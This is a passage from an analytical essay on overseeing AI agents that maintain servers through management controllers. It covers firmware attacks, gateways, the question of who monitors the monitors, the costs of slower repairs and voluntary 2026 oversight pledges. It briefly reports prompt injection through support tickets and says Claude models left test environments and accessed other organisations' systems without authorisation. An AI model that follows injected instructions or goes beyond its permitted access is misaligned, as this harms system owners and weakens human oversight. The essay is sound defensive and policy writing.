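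| Independent reference values | Would probably have revealed the backdoor when the server came back | Would probably have revealed the old firmware, if something other than the controller measured it | Would help only if the attackers changed firmware, which is unknown |
| Matched changes | A firmware change without an approved update would have stood out, if anything recorded it | An approved update followed by an unchanged measurement would have stood out | Too little known about what the attackers did |
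| Stopping and restoring | Rewriting the firmware by a separate route would have removed the backdoor | Necessary, because the rootkit blocked ordinary updates | Unknown whether any server needed it |
| Testing | A harmless marker in a returned server's firmware would have shown that cleaning missed it | Checking one update by reading the chip might have exposed the false reports | Too little known |

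This check favours the list because the list draws on the same cases, but it still gives some idea of priorities. In Cloudborne and iLOBleed, a company with a limited budget would have gained most from independent reference values, since the altered firmware stayed on the controller in both cases. The MegaRAC column is less certain because CISA did not publish its evidence. If CISA published an account of what the attackers changed, it would settle several entries.

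The main risk with an authorised agent is that it will use a valid account to give harmful instructions to healthy firmware, and none of the three cases involved this. Reference values don't help against this risk. The company would have to rely on limiting the agent's permissions and matching each change to an approval, and the three cases provide hardly any evidence of how well those measures work.

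### What the 2023 advice leaves open

The NSA and CISA guidance of June 2023 covers part of the list. According to the NSA's summary, it recommends protecting controllers' credentials and configurations, monitoring their integrity, updating them, and isolating their network connections. Industrial Cyber reports that it also recommends unique administrator accounts and scheduled firmware inspections. A company that does all this has good network coverage and a basis for checking firmware.

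CISA says that companies often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation, and Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said much the same about defences for controllers in general. These basic measures should come before any elaborate monitoring of agents, because even a well-kept transcript of an agent's actions is of little use if anyone on the office network can log in to the same controllers with a factory password.

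The advice works mainly by keeping unauthorised people out. An authorised agent is already on the separate network and has a valid account, so a company that uses one has to answer several more questions.

A unique username identifies the agent but not the model behind it. A company can replace the model and keep the account, and the new model may respond differently to the same fault. The gateway should therefore record the model's version and the task with each request. Models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, so a support ticket could lead an agent to misuse its access even if its password is strong and hasn't been stolen.

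Updates have also become more urgent. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) relays a report from Google of the first known cyberattack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent read security patches, built working exploits and breached a server. Neely doesn't mention management controllers, but a firmware fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. If agents can use that information unaided, owners have less time to install the fix.

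Nadella proposes treating models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. The comparison suits server maintenance well, since a company can limit what its agent does without first deciding whether the agent is malicious, just as it limits what a trusted engineer can do. Neely reports that Nadella said in Sydney in November that each agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee has.

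The comparison with an employee has limits, though. An employee works on a few servers at a time and may fear dismissal or prosecution. A company can run 500 copies of one agent, and if they share a flaw, all 500 may make the same mistake on the same night. Separate accounts would help to trace the copies but would not stop them from all making the same mistake. The company therefore needs to limit the total number of changes across all copies, as well as the number each copy can make.

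### Should agents have access at all?

The simplest alternative is to keep AI agents away from controllers altogether, and there is a good case for it. According to NVIDIA, a single compromised controller can provide lasting, stealthy access to a whole fleet of machines. Models have also exceeded their permitted access before. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

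A ban is also much easier to monitor than limited access. If no agent may contact a controller, any connection to one from an agent's machine warrants an alarm, and nobody has to judge whether a particular restart was sensible.

A ban takes up more staff time at companies with more servers. Suppose each server needs a manual restart once every two years. A company with 200 servers has about two restarts a week, which an engineer can easily handle. One with 10,000 servers has about 14 a day. At ten minutes each, these take a little over two hours of staff time, though an ordinary script could do many of them. An agent helps most with unfamiliar faults, because it can read the logs and work out what to try, but it is also most likely to make mistakes on them.

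A ban covers only the agents that obey it or that the company can stop. An intruder's agent would ignore the ban, and a company's own agent might come across a password during other work. The company would still need network separation, outside records and firmware checks to enforce the ban, but it could leave out much of the system for approving and matching the agent's tasks. A ban is probably the right choice for a small company, or for one that cannot yet meet the separation requirement.

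Read-only access lets the agent diagnose a fault while an engineer makes the repair. This prevents many accidents, but the restriction is only as reliable as the firmware that enforces it, as Moore's findings about limited accounts showed. An engineer who trusts the agent's diagnosis may also restart the wrong machine on its advice. The controller's log would then correctly attribute the restart to the engineer but omit the agent's role.

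A company can avoid the first weakness by copying sensor readings and logs from the controllers to a database and giving the agent access only to the database. The agent then needs neither a controller password nor access to the management network. The data may be a minute old, but that hardly matters for finding a failed fan. An agent that only diagnoses faults seldom needs more than this, so database access is a better default than a read-only login to the controllers.

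### The cost of slower repairs

When agents are allowed to make changes, requiring approval delays repairs. If a company with 10,000 servers needs 14 restarts a day and an engineer takes five minutes to approve each one, the servers lose about 70 minutes of working time a day in total, which few companies would notice. But if a power failure freezes 2,000 servers at once, approving each restart separately would take one person almost seven days of continuous work. The company then needs a single approval for the whole group, with the agent restarting perhaps 20 servers at a time and stopping if they do not recover.

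Engineers need an emergency password that works without the gateway, because the gateway may have failed in the same incident or a cooling fault may require an immediate shutdown. The company should keep the password where no agent can read it, treat every use as an alert and change it afterwards. Using the password bypasses the gateway, which is the main observer, so a passive recorder has to cover that path.

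Staff are likely to be the larger expense. Someone has to investigate mismatches, maintain the reference values and run the tests, and different people have to administer the agent and its observers. A company with two administrators can't convincingly keep those roles separate, since each has to cover for the other during holidays. It could pay an outside firm to keep the records, but it would then have to protect the records from that firm too.

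### Who observes the observers?

Every observer with access to controllers is a new target. A gateway that holds the passwords for 10,000 controllers is worth more to an intruder than any single controller. Without a gateway, though, the passwords tend to be kept in scripts, in settings files and on engineers' laptops, which are harder to protect and monitor.

That reply does not remove the danger of concentration. Suppose each gateway has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. If a single gateway handles all 10,000 controllers, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are exposed. With ten gateways that each handle 1,000, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10 per cent if the risks are independent, but each break-in exposes only 1,000 controllers. The expected number of exposed controllers is 100 in both cases. A company that could survive a partial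 outage but not a total one should prefer ten gateways, despite the extra work. It should also use passive recorders where it can. These cannot send instructions, so an intruder who takes one over gains information but no control over the servers.

A deeper objection is that every observer needs another observer to check it, without end. Nadella uses the term "nested black boxes" for a version of this problem in which one opaque model works inside an opaque control system and a second opaque model monitors it. The essay proposes predictable controls outside the model, which helps because engineers can test a gateway with fixed rules far more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

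The gateway has firmware and a controller of its own, so it needs monitoring too. But observers can check one another instead of each depending on the next. For example, the network recorder can reveal a connection that the gateway did not log.

A company can ask how many separate people or systems an intruder would have to control to put the same false account in every record. If one administrator's password gives access to the gateway, the recorder and the meter, the answer is one, however many observers there are. If three teams run them with separate accounts, the answer may be three. Raising that number from one to two is worth considerable effort, because the company then no longer has to rely on any single person or system. Later increases are worth less and take about as much effort, so at some point the company can reasonably stop, though it will still have to trust some people and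 some hardware.

### Who could impose these requirements?

A company can impose the requirements on itself, and a customer can write them into a contract with a data centre. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and the White House also announced broader arrangements that might cover firmware and server management hardware.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for AI models on 14 September. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It applies to the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page links to a public consultation on the draft. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks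 human control above finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

Those rules would be useful in a maintenance agent, which should give up on a repair rather than use a password it was not meant to have. But these accounts describe the code as a guide to how models should behave, not as a specification for servers. Outside observers would still need to confirm that a model trained to follow the code did so. Anyone who wants the final version to cover server management could use the consultation to ask for explicit rules on controllers and firmware.

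Nadella's essay of 10 October comes closer to the seven requirements. He calls for tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, controls that the organisation sets independently, and audits that do not depend on the model under examination. He also cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program should be unable to bypass or change the controls that limit it. The essay does not mention firmware or management hardware, but an agent that can administer the controller of its own log server violates that principle. However, the essay is one executive's argument and is not binding on anyone.

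The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, goes further because it includes outside auditors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title refers broadly to AI. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight in the two-page text: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

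The accord came without dates, which the companies set in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Mascellino lists xAI instead) made these commitments:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A team of its own that monitors the safety of its models |
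| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards inside the company for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members, as an aim only |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. The commitments are voluntary, and Mascellino reports that they create no new regulatory requirements, although the accord says that turning them into law may eventually make sense. President Trump called the accord morally binding. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

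Neither the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, nor the five dated commitments mention firmware or management hardware. One provision could cover them indirectly: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An agent that broke into a management controller would violate this provision, but an authorised agent that restarted the wrong servers might not, because the company intended it to have access. An auditor could therefore approve a company's monitoring after examining only transcripts and operating system logs.

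Oversight is also harder when an AI company rents its servers from a cloud provider. The company may have no access to the servers' controllers, and its auditor would have no more access than the company. Microsoft and Amazon, which both run large clouds, are not among the six. An auditor of a company that rents from them would need the provider's cooperation, or at least signed firmware reports that the auditor could verify independently.

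An auditor covering this layer could start by asking the company to list every controller that its agents can reach, identify who administers the servers that hold its records, and explain a controller event that the auditor picks at random. The auditor could also ask an engineer to restart a spare server outside the normal route and check whether this triggers an alert. These requirements could go into the auditors' contracts or the minimum standards due on 31 January, without a change to the accord.
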